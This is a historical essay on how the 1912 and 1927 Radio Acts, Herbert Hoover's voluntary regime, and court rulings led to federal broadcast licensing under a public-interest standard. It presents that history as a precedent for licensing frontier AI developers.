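# The Radio Act of 1927 and federal licensing of broadcasters as a precedent for licensing frontier AI developers

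## Why did radio come to need rules at all?

President Calvin Coolidge signed the Radio Act of 1927 on February 23 of that year. The act made it illegal to transmit by radio in the United States without a license from a new agency, the Federal Radio Commission (FRC). Congress instructed the commission to grant a license only where doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". A license here means government permission, usually limited in time and subject to conditions, to do something otherwise illegal. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) replaced the FRC in 1934 and still licenses broadcasters.

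Congress passed a radio licensing law in 1912 with ships and telegraph operators in mind. It worked tolerably until the early 1920s, when hundreds of stations started broadcasting music and talk on a couple of shared wavelengths. Listeners began to hear two programs at once, or a piercing whistle over both.

### Frequency, channels and the whistle

A radio transmitter sends out waves that rise and fall at a steady rate, called the signal's frequency. Engineers measure it in kilohertz (kHz), or thousands of cycles per second. They can also describe a signal by its wavelength, the distance from one crest to the next. Dividing the speed of light by either figure gives the other, so shorter wavelengths mean higher frequencies, and a wavelength of 360 meters is about 833 kHz. The spectrum is the range of frequencies that can carry signals. American officials mostly used wavelengths until 1923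 and frequencies afterwards.

Speech and music vary the strength of a station's radio wave, which spreads the signal a few kilohertz to either side of its nominal frequency. Each station therefore needs a channel, a narrow band of frequencies. From 1923 the government spaced channels 10 kHz apart, equivalent to 3 meters at a wavelength of 300 meters (*Radio Broadcast*, 1923). Stations in the same town needed more room, because an average receiver close to two of them could not separate their signals. According to *Building the Broadcast Band*, by the radio historian Thomas H. White (2008), the Commerce Department kept the larger stations in any one locality at least 50 kHz apart, which left a city with about one channel in five.

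Interference occurs when one radio signal spoils another on the same or a nearby frequency. Listeners sometimes heard two programs at once, but more often, and over far greater distances, they heard a whistle, which engineers call a heterodyne. If two stations both aim for 833 kHz but one slips to 830 kHz, their waves fall in and out of step 3,000 times a second, and the combined signal swells and fades at that rate. A receiver turns changes in signal strength into sound, so the listener hears a steady 3 kHz tone over the program. The tone disappears only if the stations stay within about 0.05 kHz of each other.

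Hardly any station in the early 1920s could stay on its assigned wavelength except by luck. WHAS in Louisville owned one of the best transmitters on the market. Every four or five months, a government inspector turned a knob there until his meter read 360 meters, then marked the spot in pencil on an aluminum disk. The manager estimated that the station then stayed within five or ten meters of its wavelength, as long as the janitor did not rub off the mark. White calculates that ten meters either way covers a range from about 810 to 855 kHz, or more than four of the later channels. Some stations also shifted frequency when the wind swung their antennas.

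The whistle also carried much farther than the programs did. White cites an estimate that it reached ten times as far as the interference between the programs themselves, which would mean roughly a hundred times the area. A program is worth hearing only where its signal is strong, but even a faint signal from a distant station can produce a whistle when it mixes with the signal of the station people want to hear. A station can therefore ruin reception in places where its own broadcast is unintelligible.

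Interference between stations continued after the 1927 Act. In the FRC's first year or so, a Wyoming listener complained to the magazine Radio Broadcast that practically every strong station near the east coast shared a frequency with a powerful one in the west. The listener thought the two stations probably did each other no harm at home but together wrecked reception in the Rocky Mountains. A little later, a speaker on WOR, a large station in Newark, New Jersey, said in a talk printed in Radio Broadcast that a Missouri station nearly a thousand miles away often spoiled WOR's programs at places within 30 to 35 miles of Newark and New York. The listeners affected were often far from the station that caused the interference, and its owner had little reason to think about them.

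### Why signals travel farther at night

Distance would have prevented much of this interference if signals behaved at night as they do by day. Part of a station's signal, the groundwave, follows the surface of the earth and weakens as it travels, faster at short wavelengths than at long ones. By day, listeners received only the groundwave on the wavelengths used for broadcasting. Another part, the skywave, travels up to the ionosphere, a set of layers of charged particles high in the atmosphere. In daylight a lower layer, the D layer, absorbs the skywave before it can reach the higher ones. The D layer disappears after dark, and the higher layers then reflect the skywave back to earth, so a station with a modest daytime range can reach listeners many hundreds of miles away.

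For a while this hardly mattered, because most people owned crystal sets, which picked up only strong signals. Sets with vacuum-tube amplifiers were thousands of times more sensitive. As they spread in the early 1920s, listeners began to hear distant stations and the whistles they caused in the evening, when most people were listening.

Better transmitters could even make interference worse. In September 1922 the Commerce Department opened a wavelength of 400 meters to better-equipped stations. A few months later, a listener in Murfreesboro, Tennessee, complained that the good stations now all came in together. Their transmitters were accurate enough to stay on 400 meters, whereas before the stations had been scattered around 360.

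Affordable, precise frequency control was about ten years away, and so were directional antennas suited to these frequencies, which can aim a signal away from another station's listeners. Until then, two stations on one channel could avoid interfering with each other at night only if they were very far apart, took turns, or cut their power after dark, or if one of them broadcast only during the day. Each of these options reduced some station's airtime or audience.

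### The Radio Act of 1912

The United States came late to radio law. In 1906, American delegates in Berlin signed an international agreement that called for licensing ship stations, but the Senate did not ratify it until April 3, 1912. In the meantime, Congress had only passed a 1910 requirement that larger ships carry radio equipment. Eleven days after the Senate's vote, the Titanic struck an iceberg. Broadband Breakfast's *After the Titanic Sank, Congress Passed America's First Major Radio Law* (2026) recounts that a cargo ship, the Californian, was nearer than the liner that came to the rescue, but its only radio operator had switched off his set. White's *Early Government Regulation (1903-1941)* says the disaster helped spur calls for stronger regulation, though the order of events suggests that some kind of law was already coming.

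The Act to Regulate Radio Communication (U.S. Congress, 1912), which became law on August 13, 1912, banned transmitting across state lines or abroad without a license from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor (the Secretary of Commerce from 1913). Offenders faced a fine of up to $500 and could lose their equipment. Only citizens and American companies could hold a license, and each license had to state the station's owner, location, purpose, wavelengths and hours.

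Most of the act's detail concerned ships and telegraphy. Congress wrote nineteen regulations into it. Every station had to give absolute priority to distress signals, and public shore stations had to listen for ships at regular intervals. The government kept the wavelengths from 600 to 1,600 meters, which then had some of the best range over land and sea. Amateurs got 200 meters or less, then considered nearly useless. One regulation made it a crime, punishable by up to three months in prison, to reveal a message to anyone but its addressee. That rule made sense for telegrams but did not suit broadcasts, which are meant for the general public.

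Congress gave the Secretary little guidance on whether he could refuse an applicant. He was to grant licenses "upon application therefor", and they were "revocable for cause". Congress did give a ground for refusal when it barred new commercial shore stations within fifteen nautical miles of certain naval and military stations, but it gave none for a wavelength that was already full. Broadband Breakfast describes the act as obliging the Secretary to license every citizen who applied. The courts later adopted that reading, but the act's wording is less definite.

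The law was equally unclear about wavelengths. A license had to state which ones a station could use, but another clause let stations use additional wavelengths outside the government's band. According to White, opinions on the Secretary's power over broadcasting ranged from complete authority to virtually none. Before 1920, a typical applicant wanted to reach one particular shore station and two applicants rarely asked for the same wavelength, so few people had reason to raise the question.

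### From one station to more than five hundred

During the First World War the government shut down or took over all private radio equipment. Vacuum-tube transmitters improved greatly during the war, which made regular broadcasting of speech and music practical. On November 2, 1920, the Westinghouse Electric and Manufacturing Company broadcast the presidential election returns from East Pittsburgh to perhaps 100 receivers. Several other stations did the same that night, but Westinghouse stood out because it followed up with a daily schedule.

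Its station, KDKA, was the only one with a license for regular broadcasting in 1920, by the count that the historian Erik Barnouw, in *A Tower in Babel*, gives. A few others joined it in 1921, and more than 500 went on the air in 1922. White's tally from the official lists puts the total at 29 authorizations by the end of 1921, and then:

| Date | Stations authorized | Of these, authorized for 360 meters |
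|---|---|---|
| March 10, 1922 | 67 | 65 |
| April 30, 1922 | 223 | 216 |
| June 30, 1922 | 378 | 370 |
| March 1, 1923 | 556 | 524 |

An applicant needed little more than American citizenship, the equipment, and a technician with the right operator's certificate to get a license. In January 1923, when hundreds of broadcasters already had licenses, the Commerce Department's Radio Service Bulletin advertised for more of the inspectors who supervised them, at $1,800 to $2,200 a year. The notice described the job as primarily checking the radio apparatus on steamships.

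The crowding on 360 meters came about partly by accident. Westinghouse had asked for a special wavelength for its own stations in 1921, and the Commerce Department then assigned the same one to everybody else. On December 1, 1921, the department set aside two wavelengths for broadcasting, 485 meters for government crop and weather reports and 360 meters for what the Radio Service Bulletin listed as news, entertainment, lectures, sermons and the like. The Agriculture Department controlled the schedules on 485 meters, and stations there had few problems with interference. On 360 meters, the stations in each area had to agree on who would transmit when, and most of them wanted the early evening. By the middle of 1922, ten stations around New York City were sharing the wavelength. In a few places talks broke down, and two stations transmitted at the same time until public annoyance drove them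 to compromise.

The Department of Commerce gave broadcasters more frequencies in stages. It added 400 meters in 1922, and in April 1923 it announced that it would open a whole band, from 550 to 1350 kHz in steps of 10. Stations of up to 500 watts would use the upper part of the band, and stronger ones, up to 1,000 watts, the lower. The plan in the Radio Service Bulletin (1923) let stations stay on 360 meters, but almost all had left by April 1925. In November 1924 the department extended the band to 1500 kHz. It could not extend the band below 550 kHz because ships used 500 kHz for distress calls. Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, made these assignments on legal authority that a federal court later found he lacked.

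Broadcasters had 96 channels to share. In the mid-1920s there were between 500 and 600 stations, or five or six per channel on average. At night, two stations on the same channel could interfere with each other from opposite ends of the country.

### Who ran the stations, and who paid

According to Barnouw, the license holders in January 1923 included 72 universities, colleges and schools, 69 newspapers, 29 department stores and 12 religious organizations. Telephone companies, makers and sellers of electrical equipment, several city governments and a few car dealers, theaters and banks also held licenses. Many stations had started in an amateur's garage or attic. The department stopped amateurs from broadcasting in January 1922, supposedly temporarily, and those who wanted to continue had to become licensed broadcasters.

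Almost none of these stations earned money directly. Westinghouse paid for its broadcasts partly from its profits on receivers, and this could work very well. Its Chicago station, KYW, opened in November 1921 broadcasting only the performances of the Chicago Civic Opera. Barnouw reports that the city had about 1,300 receivers at the start of the opera season and 20,000 by the end. Performers cost little or nothing at first. When a musical comedy dropped out of the schedule at WJZ, the Westinghouse station in Newark, the bandleader Vincent Lopez brought his orchestra from Manhattan the next day and played for an hour and a half for free.

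Other station owners had vaguer reasons for broadcasting. Newspapers went into radio largely to find out what it would do to their business. A writer in Radio Broadcast described a company that listed its station in the accounts as employee welfare, while insiders called it "the chief's toy". Another contributor to the magazine thought colleges broadcast for much the same reason they built up football teams.

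It was doubtful whether owners could keep subsidizing their stations. Radio Broadcast (1922) carried a warning that manufacturers might no longer be able to bear the expense once equipment sales slowed. The American Telephone & Telegraph Company (AT&T) was already testing an alternative, selling airtime to anyone who wanted to address the public. In the two years or so after October 1922, the number of newspaper stations fell to 42, little more than half the earlier figure, while religious stations tripled to 31 and educational stations grew by half. Lewis Elton Weeks wrote in a study of early radio that equipment needed frequent replacement and most owners soon found the subsidies too expensive. Stations closed constantly, but new owners kept taking their places, so the crowding continued.

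This history comes up in arguments over artificial intelligence because some people want the government to license frontier AI developers, the companies that build AI models among the most capable yet made. Congress set up a similar system for radio within seven years of the first regular broadcasts, and there is now almost a century of experience with how it turned out.

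## How did Hoover regulate radio without legal authority, and why did it collapse?

Herbert Hoover took over the Commerce Department in 1921. The radio licensing law he administered gave him little guidance on whom he could refuse, but he controlled broadcasting for five years anyway. He called the industry to a series of conferences, wrote its recommendations into the licenses he issued, and relied on stations to comply. In 1923 a court ruled that he could not refuse a qualified applicant, and in 1926 another ruled that he could not hold a station to its assigned hours or wavelength. Hoover then stopped trying to enforce them, and for seven and a half months stations chose their own channels.

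### The radio conferences, 1922 to 1925

The first conference met in February 1922 and had thirteen members, mostly engineers and officials. They began their resolutions, in the Radio Service Bulletin's *Report of Department of Commerce Conference on Radio Telephony* (1922), by asking Congress to give the Secretary "adequate legal authority" over who could set up a station and how it operated. They also wanted him to stop granting licenses in a region once stations had taken every wavelength there, and to ban direct advertising. Hoover argued publicly for legislation too, calling the situation "simply intolerable" in *The Urgent Need for Radio Legislation*, an article for the magazine Radio Broadcast. Congress did not pass a law for another five years.

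The second conference, in March 1923, planned a wide band of channels to relieve the crowding on 360 meters. The department sorted stations into three classes. The table combines the limits in the Radio Service Bulletin with the numbers Hoover gave in October 1924.

| Class | Frequencies | Power | Stations, October 1924 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 to 1,350 kHz | Up to 500 watts | 387 |
| B | 550 to 800 and 870 to 1,000 kHz | 500 to 1,000 watts | 57 |
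| C | 833 kHz (360 meters) | Mostly low | 86 |

Class B stations got the best treatment. Each of five zones across the country had ten class B channels, and the conference hoped every such station could have its own. In return, the department expected class B stations to meet conditions on their programming. According to the Department of Commerce's *Proceedings of the Fourth National Radio Conference* (1926), they were originally not supposed to play phonograph records. The 1923 conference also wanted a standard for program quality. A station's access to a good channel therefore depended partly on what it broadcast, years before Congress adopted a public-interest test.

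By October 1924 there were too few class B channels for the stations that needed them. Hoover told the third conference that the 57 class B stations had 44 channels between them, of which only 33 seemed desirable. Thirty-four of the stations had to divide time with another, according to his speech in the Department of Commerce's *Recommendations for Regulation of Radio Adopted by the Third National Radio Conference* (1924). The other 23 had a channel to themselves or shared one with a station far enough away that both could broadcast at once. Owners were building or considering 46 more stations. The department widened the band the next month, but by February 1925 it was "despairing" of finding channels for newcomers, in the words of Radio Digest's *Class B Waves Set for Time at Least* (1925).

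When about 500 people met for the fourth conference in November 1925, the country had 578 stations, and more than 175 applications for new licenses were waiting. Stations of 500 watts or more had raised their combined power from 67,500 to 236,500 watts in a year, so they had to be farther apart to share a channel. The United States had informally left six of the 96 channels to Canada. Hoover put the number available to American broadcasters at 89, all of which already had at least one station.

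Hoover did not want to divide airtime among stations any further. A good station now cost more than $150,000 to build and often $100,000 a year to run, and most of that cost was the same whether it broadcast one day a week or seven. He argued that half a dozen good stations broadcasting full time would serve a community much better than eighteen that each had a third of the week.

The conference agreed and asked the department to license no new stations until the number of stations had fallen. It also resolved that the privilege of broadcasting should be based on service to the listener. Hoover stopped granting new broadcasting licenses. But the people who gave him this advice had an interest in limiting new stations. The committee behind both resolutions included David Sarnoff and Powel Crosley, whose companies already had stations. The National Association of Broadcasters, the station owners'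 trade group, wanted any new law to give "due consideration" to existing stations.

### Why most stations complied

Hoover could do little to force stations to obey, but for several years he rarely needed to. Most stations thought his assignments reasonable and kept to them, according to the National Archives' *When New Communications Media Reach Maturity*. Owners had helped make the rules and knew the industry needed them. Hoover told the 1924 conference that radio was the only industry that would "die of its own confusion" unless everyone kept to strict rules of conduct.

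The 1923 plan also required little of stations. A station that stayed on 360 meters only had to put up with more interference, while one that moved might get its own channel for the whole evening. Later, when the band was full, the stations already on the air benefited from Hoover's refusal to admit more. At the end of the 1925 conference, the members even promised to support him if he departed from their recommendations in individual cases where he thought that would serve the public better.

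Owners may also have overestimated Hoover's powers. Time magazine told readers in 1923 that broadcasters would have to keep to the new wavelengths "under penalty". The 1912 act provided for fines, but nobody had established that they applied to a station that used a wavelength other than the one in its license.

The most famous protest came from the evangelist Aimee Semple McPherson, who supposedly telegraphed Hoover to call off his "minions of Satan" after inspectors objected to her station's wandering wavelength. Hoover told the story himself, but it may not be true. A reader commenting on the National Archives page, citing research by the radio historian Jim Hilliker, doubts that anyone sent such a telegram. The economist Thomas Hazlett, one of Hoover's sharpest critics, writes in a 2017 Clemson University article that McPherson did return to her spot on the dial.

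### *Hoover v. Intercity Radio*

The first serious legal challenge came from Intercity Radio, a telegraph company that had sent wireless telegrams between New York and other cities since January 1920 under Commerce Department licenses. The last license expired on November 12, 1921, and Hoover refused to issue another, saying he could find no wavelength on which the company would not interfere with government and private stations.

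Intercity sued for a writ of mandamus, a court order that compels an official to carry out a duty. It argued that it had met every requirement of the 1912 act, so the Secretary had to issue the license. Hoover replied that the decision was wholly within his discretion. A trial court sided with Intercity, and Hoover appealed. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc.* (1923), the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether the Secretary could deny a license to a qualified applicant because the airwaves were crowded.

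On February 5, 1923, the appeals court ruled that Hoover could not refuse a license. According to a student brief of the case, Bethel University's *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc*, the judges reasoned that Congress knew stations would interfere with each other, because the act required a license to state wavelengths and hours "for the prevention of interference". They concluded that Congress had meant to limit interference by regulating stations rather than by keeping them off the air. They also considered a statement by the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, who had told his colleagues that it was "compulsory" for the Secretary to issue a license on application.

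Under the ruling, Hoover had to give Intercity a license but could choose its wavelength, and the Supreme Court later summarized the decision the same way. He could therefore put a new station on a crowded channel and leave the stations there to divide the week's airtime. The judges did not settle what he could do if a station ignored its assigned wavelength, because Intercity had not done that.

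Hoover went on regulating broadcasters much as before. Six weeks after the appeals court's ruling, his second conference resolved that the 1912 act clearly allowed the department to withhold or cancel licenses to prevent interference. The members offered to help him defend this view in court and wanted to ask every organization in the business to agree to it. Their opinion could not change the statute, but it suggested that few of them would sue. At the end of 1925, Hoover stopped licensing new broadcasters, which the appeals court had said he could not do.

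### *United States v. Zenith Radio*

The Zenith Radio Corporation of Chicago made receivers and ran a station, WJAZ, to help sell them. In 1925 it finished a powerful new transmitter in the suburb of Mount Prospect, but the department had no class B channel left for it. General Electric's Denver station, KOA, had 930 kHz to itself and went silent on Thursday nights so that people in the city could listen for distant stations. Zenith's president, E. F. McDonald, suggested that WJAZ use the channel then. The resulting license allowed WJAZ two hours a week, from ten o'clock to midnight on Thursdays, and only when KOA was not using the wavelength.

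McDonald soon wanted more. He was on the legislation committee of the fourth conference, which recommended that Congress let the Secretary set every station's wavelength, power and hours. On December 19, 1925, less than six weeks after the conference ended, WJAZ broadcast in violation of its license. By early January it had moved to 910 kHz, one of the six channels left to Canada, and was broadcasting longer hours. The government accused the station of piracy and ordered it back to 930. McDonald refused, and in February WJAZ broadcast an operetta called "The Pirate" and sent out photographs of its engineers in costume.

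The government had already brought a criminal case against Zenith and McDonald in January. Zenith admitted what it had done, so Judge James H. Wilkerson, of the federal trial court in northern Illinois, had only to decide whether the 1912 act made it an offense to break the conditions the Secretary had put in a license.

Wilkerson decided on April 16, 1926, that it did not. According to the Bethel University brief, he found that Congress had written the regulations into the act itself, so the Secretary could enforce them but not create his own. A license had to state the station's hours, but Congress had not said how the Secretary should determine them or choose between two stations that wanted the same hours. Wilkerson would not convict anyone under a law that was ambiguous on this point.

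McDonald had expected a narrower victory, because WJAZ was one of a few stations with "developmental" licenses, which he believed were free of the normal restrictions. But Wilkerson's reasoning applied to every broadcaster in the country.

Most owners had more to lose than to gain from a fight with Hoover. But McDonald could use his expensive transmitter only two hours a week, and even the publicity from a fight would benefit his company, which sold radios. When he refused to cooperate, the department needed a law to enforce its restrictions and turned out not to have one. Voluntary rules for frontier AI developers would be vulnerable to the same kind of defection, as would federal restrictions like those of 2026 if a court found that no statute supported them.

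### The Attorney General's opinion

Hoover now had two rulings that were hard to reconcile. The first let him choose a station's wavelength, but the second left him unable to punish a station for using a different one. The Commerce Department asked the Attorney General to clarify its authority. *A request for decision on radio law* (1926), a notice in the journal of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, described the main issue as whether the department could assign particular wavelengths to particular stations, and called this "the key to the whole regulation".

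William Donovan, the Acting Attorney General, answered on July 8, 1926. According to a federal court's summary three years later in *United States v. American Bond & Mortgage Co.*, his opinion was that the Secretary had no authority to assign channels, fix hours, limit power, or grant licenses for a limited time, but still had to license everyone who applied. The appeals court had imposed that duty on Hoover in 1923, but had left him the power that Donovan now said he lacked.

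Hoover announced that he would stop exercising these powers. Congress could not replace them quickly. The House had passed a radio bill in March and the Senate its own version on July 2, but the two chambers did not settle their differences until the following winter.

### The disorder of July 1926 to February 1927

The best figures for what followed come from the first annual report of the Federal Radio Commission (1927). The commission took over regulation of 732 stations, 154 more than Hoover had counted in November 1925. Hoover had stopped admitting new stations before Donovan's opinion, so most of this growth probably came after it. Because stations also kept closing, more than 154 new ones must have opened. The average across the 89 channels rose from about six and a half stations per channel to more than eight.

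Many existing stations also moved to better channels, the commission reported, regardless of who was already there. Another 129 operated in the gaps between the regular channels, in many cases only 1 to 5 kHz from another station. A signal halfway between two channels is just 5 kHz from each, which is close enough to cause a whistle on both. The commission estimated that each of these stations created interference on three wavelengths, its own and the ones on either side. It also found 41 American stations on or overlapping Canada's six channels.

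The commission did not total the power increases. Its first temporary permits lowered the maximum power for a number of stations, particularly in crowded residential districts, which suggests that some had raised their power well beyond what their neighbors could tolerate.

Some station owners also began to claim that they owned their wavelengths, and in the autumn an Illinois court protected a station that had been on its channel first. In December Congress passed a stopgap resolution limiting the length of licenses, and the Radio Act followed in February.

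These numbers support a more moderate description than "chaos", the word the commission and most later accounts use. Even if no station was both off the scale and on a Canadian channel, the two groups together made up less than a quarter of the total. But a minority could do a great deal of damage, because a whistle carried much farther than a program. There is also no count of the stations that moved between regular channels, and those moves may have been just as harmful.

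It is also hard to say how much worse things were than before. In a passage from his book quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Hazlett's Political Spectrum*, Hazlett puts all of the chaos between July 9, 1926, and the signing of the Radio Act. Reason (2024) points out that the commission later described 1921 to 1926 as "five years of orderly development". That seems too generous, since the fourth conference complained of "serious interference" in 1925 and listeners had been writing to magazines about whistles since 1922. Still, the disorder clearly became much worse once stations could move as they pleased.

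### Did Hoover want to lose?

In *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990), Hazlett suggests that Hoover let the system collapse on purpose. *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) quotes Hazlett's claim that chaos "was strategically introduced into the political process" to pressure Congress. Hoover did not appeal the Zenith ruling or, on Hazlett's account, try to keep voluntary cooperation going, and Hazlett finds this passivity inexplicable unless it was deliberate.

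Hoover had a motive to let his improvised system fail. He had wanted a radio law since 1922, and Congress had little reason to hurry while the system worked. In a line from his memoirs that the Hoover Institution quotes, he blamed the difficulty of getting a law partly on "the very success of the voluntary system". His department also asked for the legal opinion that ended the system.

Hoover's failure to appeal is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zenith was a criminal case and the government has only a limited right to appeal when it loses one. The Justice Department would also have had to agree to an appeal. Wilkerson's ruling did not bind courts elsewhere, so Hoover could perhaps have sought a case against another station before another judge. But after July 8, he would have had to ask the Justice Department to prosecute under a reading of the law that its acting head had just rejected.

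The strategy would have been especially risky for Hoover, because he feared above all that broadcasters would end up owning their channels. According to the passages from his memoirs in Radio Survivor, many broadcasters were already demanding permanent private rights when he took office, which he compared to owning a navigable waterway. Every month without regulation gave stations more time to establish such claims, and some were doing so in court by the end of 1926.

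Moss and Fein are noncommittal about whether Hoover had a strategy. The evidence fits at least as well with a simpler account in which McDonald forced the issue, Hoover lost, and he then saw no reason to preserve a system he had been asking Congress to replace for four years. On that account, he was an opportunist but did not plan the collapse. He also did not need chaos to get Congress to take up the subject, because both the House and Senate had voted for a radio bill before the disorder began, though it may have hurried them into a compromise.

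## What did the 1927 Act create, and what did "public interest" mean?

The Radio Act of 1927 gave the government powers that Hoover had lacked. It could now turn applicants away, set a station's frequency, power and hours, and punish a station that ignored those limits. Congress told officials to use these powers as the "public interest, convenience, or necessity" required, but it did not define the phrase. The FRC developed its own interpretation in 1928 and 1929, and the Supreme Court upheld the standard in 1933.

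### The main provisions

The opening section of the *United States Radio Act of 1927* (U.S. Congress, 1927) allowed private parties the use of a channel for a limited time, "but not the ownership thereof". Even a station that aimed only at listeners in its own state needed a license if its signal or the interference it caused crossed state lines, as happened with practically every broadcaster at night.

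The table compares the government's powers under the 1927 act with its powers under the 1912 act, as Judge Wilkerson and the Acting Attorney General read it in 1926.

| Could the government... | 1912 act | 1927 act |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a qualified applicant? | No | Yes, unless a license would serve the public interest, convenience, or necessity |
| Choose a station's frequency, power and hours? | No | Yes |
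| Limit the length of a license? | No | Yes, and to no more than three years for broadcasters |
| Punish a station for breaking the terms of its license? | No | Yes, with a fine of up to $500 per offense and possible loss of the license |

Broadcasting without a license became a crime punishable by up to $5,000 in fines and five years in prison. Anyone who wanted to build a station had to get a construction permit first, so a company could no longer put up an expensive transmitter and then look for a channel, as Zenith had. Some owners claimed a channel because they had used it first, so Congress required every applicant to waive any such claim against the government, in writing, before getting a license.

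Some applicants were ineligible whatever service they offered. Foreigners could not hold licenses, and neither could a company with a foreign director or with more than a fifth of its voting stock in foreign hands. The licensing authority also had to refuse any company that a federal court had "finally adjudged guilty" of unlawfully monopolizing radio communication, for example through its control of the manufacture of equipment. This bar covered only monopolizing that took place after the act, and it applied only once the judgment was final.

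Congress said less about programs. Section 29 denied the licensing authority "the power of censorship" and forbade any condition that would interfere with free speech, but it also banned "obscene, indecent, or profane language". Section 4 let the commission prescribe the nature of the service that each station was to provide. That power is hard to separate from censorship, because a broadcaster's service consists of what it broadcasts. The commission later refused to renew some licenses partly because of what the owners had said on the air.

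Section 18 required a station that let one candidate for an office use its microphone to offer the same opportunity to the others, and it prohibited the station from censoring what they said. A station could avoid the obligation by turning all the candidates away. *Radio Act of 1927*, an article from Middle Tennessee State University, calls this section a forerunner of the equal time rule, which still applies to broadcasters.

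### A commission for one year

The two chambers of Congress had disagreed mainly about who should hold these powers. Representative Wallace White of Maine wanted to leave licensing with the Secretary of Commerce, while Senator Clarence Dill of Washington wanted an independent commission. Dill's supporters did not want one cabinet member to decide who could broadcast. The Secretary at the time was Hoover, who won the presidency in 1928.

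The negotiators compromised by giving each side what it wanted for part of the time. For a year after its first meeting, the commission would decide everything. The Secretary would then take over all its powers except the power to revoke licenses. The commission would still decide disputed cases, including any application that drew a protest within ten days, and anyone harmed by one of the Secretary's decisions could ask it for a new hearing. The House accepted this compromise on January 29, 1927, and the Senate on February 18, five days before Coolidge signed it.

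Congress divided the country into five zones, and the president appointed one commissioner from each with the Senate's consent. No more than three could belong to the same party, and none could have a financial interest in broadcasting or in making or selling radio equipment. Congress evidently expected the work to shrink after the first year, because it set a salary of $10,000 for that year and $30 per day of work afterwards. A commissioner would have had to work about 333 days at the daily rate to earn the first-year salary.

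Congress kept postponing the handover, and it never took place. The Federal Radio Commission (1930) dates the end of its temporary status to December 18, 1929. Louis Caldwell, a former general counsel of the commission, wrote in Radio Broadcast a few months later that the section containing the compromise was "almost unintelligible". He still thought a single official could handle routine matters, such as most renewals, more efficiently than a commission.

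### A phrase from railroad and utility law

Congress took the public-interest standard from the regulation of railroads and public utilities. Many states required a company to get a certificate of "public convenience and necessity" before it could build infrastructure such as a gasworks or a streetcar line, and since 1920 federal law had required one for new railroad lines. The regulator asked whether a community needed the service and whether a new supplier would wastefully duplicate an existing one.

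In railroad regulation, "public interest" had a fairly specific meaning. In *New York Central Securities Corp. v. United States* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the term meant the public's interest in adequate transportation, not the public welfare in general.

Adequate broadcasting is harder to define than adequate utility service. A utility regulator can look at how many customers want a service and what they pay for it, but listeners paid nothing for programs. Railroad regulators often had to decide whether to allow a second line, while radio regulators had to decide whose programs were worth more when several stations wanted the same channel. The act listed "interest", "convenience" and "necessity" in different orders in different sections and did not explain whether they were separate tests.

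### The commission's statement of August 1928

In May 1928 the Federal Radio Commission (FRC) wrote to a long list of stations that it was not satisfied that renewing their licenses would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity," and summoned them to hearings in July. Critics there repeatedly faulted the commission for not saying what the phrase meant, and some stations argued that its vagueness made the law unconstitutional. The commission published its answer on August 23, after hearing the cases. The statement appears in the *FRC Annual Report* for 1928.

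The commissioners declined to define "public interest". They thought no definition could cover every case that might arise, and pointed out that the Supreme Court had upheld laws with phrases just as general, such as "unfair methods of competition". The standard also had to apply to ships, aircraft and amateurs as well as broadcasters. The commissioners expected the Supreme Court to settle its meaning case by case, but they were prepared to state some principles for broadcasting.

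Several of these were technical. The commissioners would rather have slightly fewer broadcasters than let listeners suffer interference. They would not license a station that lacked adequate equipment to control its frequency. For the time being they allowed an error of 0.5 kHz, which was about ten times too much to prevent the whistle of interfering stations. They thought a station of 500 watts or more generally did not belong in the middle of a crowded neighborhood. They were also wary of weak stations in large cities, because such a station reached only a small area and made its frequency useless to everyone else in town.

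Other principles concerned programs. The commissioners objected to city stations that mostly played phonograph records, since listeners could buy these in a shop, but were more tolerant of records in small towns. Advertising had to be incidental to some real service. The commissioners thought listeners usually disliked hearing merchandise prices read out, though they conceded that people in Iowa seemed to feel differently. They warned broadcasters not to use their airtime to abuse a local rival, and expected every station to keep to a published schedule. They would also consider an applicant's character, finances and record.

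The commissioners concluded that the public interest standard was comparative, so a station could lose its place without having done anything wrong. Because more people wanted to broadcast than the channels could accommodate, stations that gave the least service "must be sacrificed for those who give the most".

The Federal Radio Commission could refuse to renew a license more easily than it could revoke one. To revoke a license, it had to state a cause listed in the act and give 30 days' notice, and a station that asked for a hearing could stay on the air until the hearing ended. None of these requirements applied when a license expired. In September 1928 the commission ruled that it did not have to bring any charge against a station seeking renewal, because the station had the burden of showing that it served the public. Congress had allowed terms of up to three years, but the commission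 then usually issued licenses for 90 days, so it could require this showing four times a year and had little need to revoke licenses.

The commission's handling of evidence also put stations at a disadvantage. It excluded the thousands of letters and petitions that stations offered in their support, because the writers had not sworn to them. It let stations describe the number of letters and petitions and who had signed them, and claimed that the exclusion benefited stations because it also kept the commission's own mail from listeners out of the record. Yet in the August statement, the commission cited "thousands and thousands of letters" as proof that people disliked hearing prices on the air.

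### *Great Lakes* and the "propaganda stations"

The Federal Radio Commission (FRC) gave its fullest account of good programming in 1929, in a dispute between three high-powered Chicago-area stations. Their owners were the Great Lakes Broadcasting Company, the Agriculture Broadcasting Company and Wilbur Glenn Voliva, who led a church in Zion, Illinois. The *FRC Annual Report* for 1929 contains extracts from the commission's reasoning.

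The commissioners began with priority, favoring the station with the longer record of continuous service when two stations had otherwise equal claims. They insisted that priority gave nobody a right against the government, and a newer station could still win if its service was substantially better or if it came from a part of the country with less than its fair share of stations.

To decide which service was better, the commissioners returned to utility law and asked what kind of utility a station was. A telegraph company has to accept messages from everyone on equal terms. If broadcasters had the same duty, anyone could demand airtime, and the commissioners feared this would crowd out most of the better programs. They instead compared a station to an electric company, which owes its customers good light but can choose where it buys its coal. On this view, a station's duty was to its listeners,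 and its managers could choose the speakers.

To the commission, good service meant "a well-rounded program" with something for every substantial group of listeners. Its list included classical and lighter music, religion, education, public events, weather, market reports and news. A station that discussed public questions should also leave room for opposing views. Section 18 required this only for candidates, but the commissioners extended the principle to every important public issue.

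The commissioners concluded that there was no room for every school of thought to have "its mouthpiece in the ether". They called stations that existed to promote a doctrine "propaganda stations", but said they did not mean the term as an insult. In their view, people with a cause should seek time on general stations, where the microphone would "undoubtedly be available" if the public cared enough about their views. Anyone refused time could complain to the commission.

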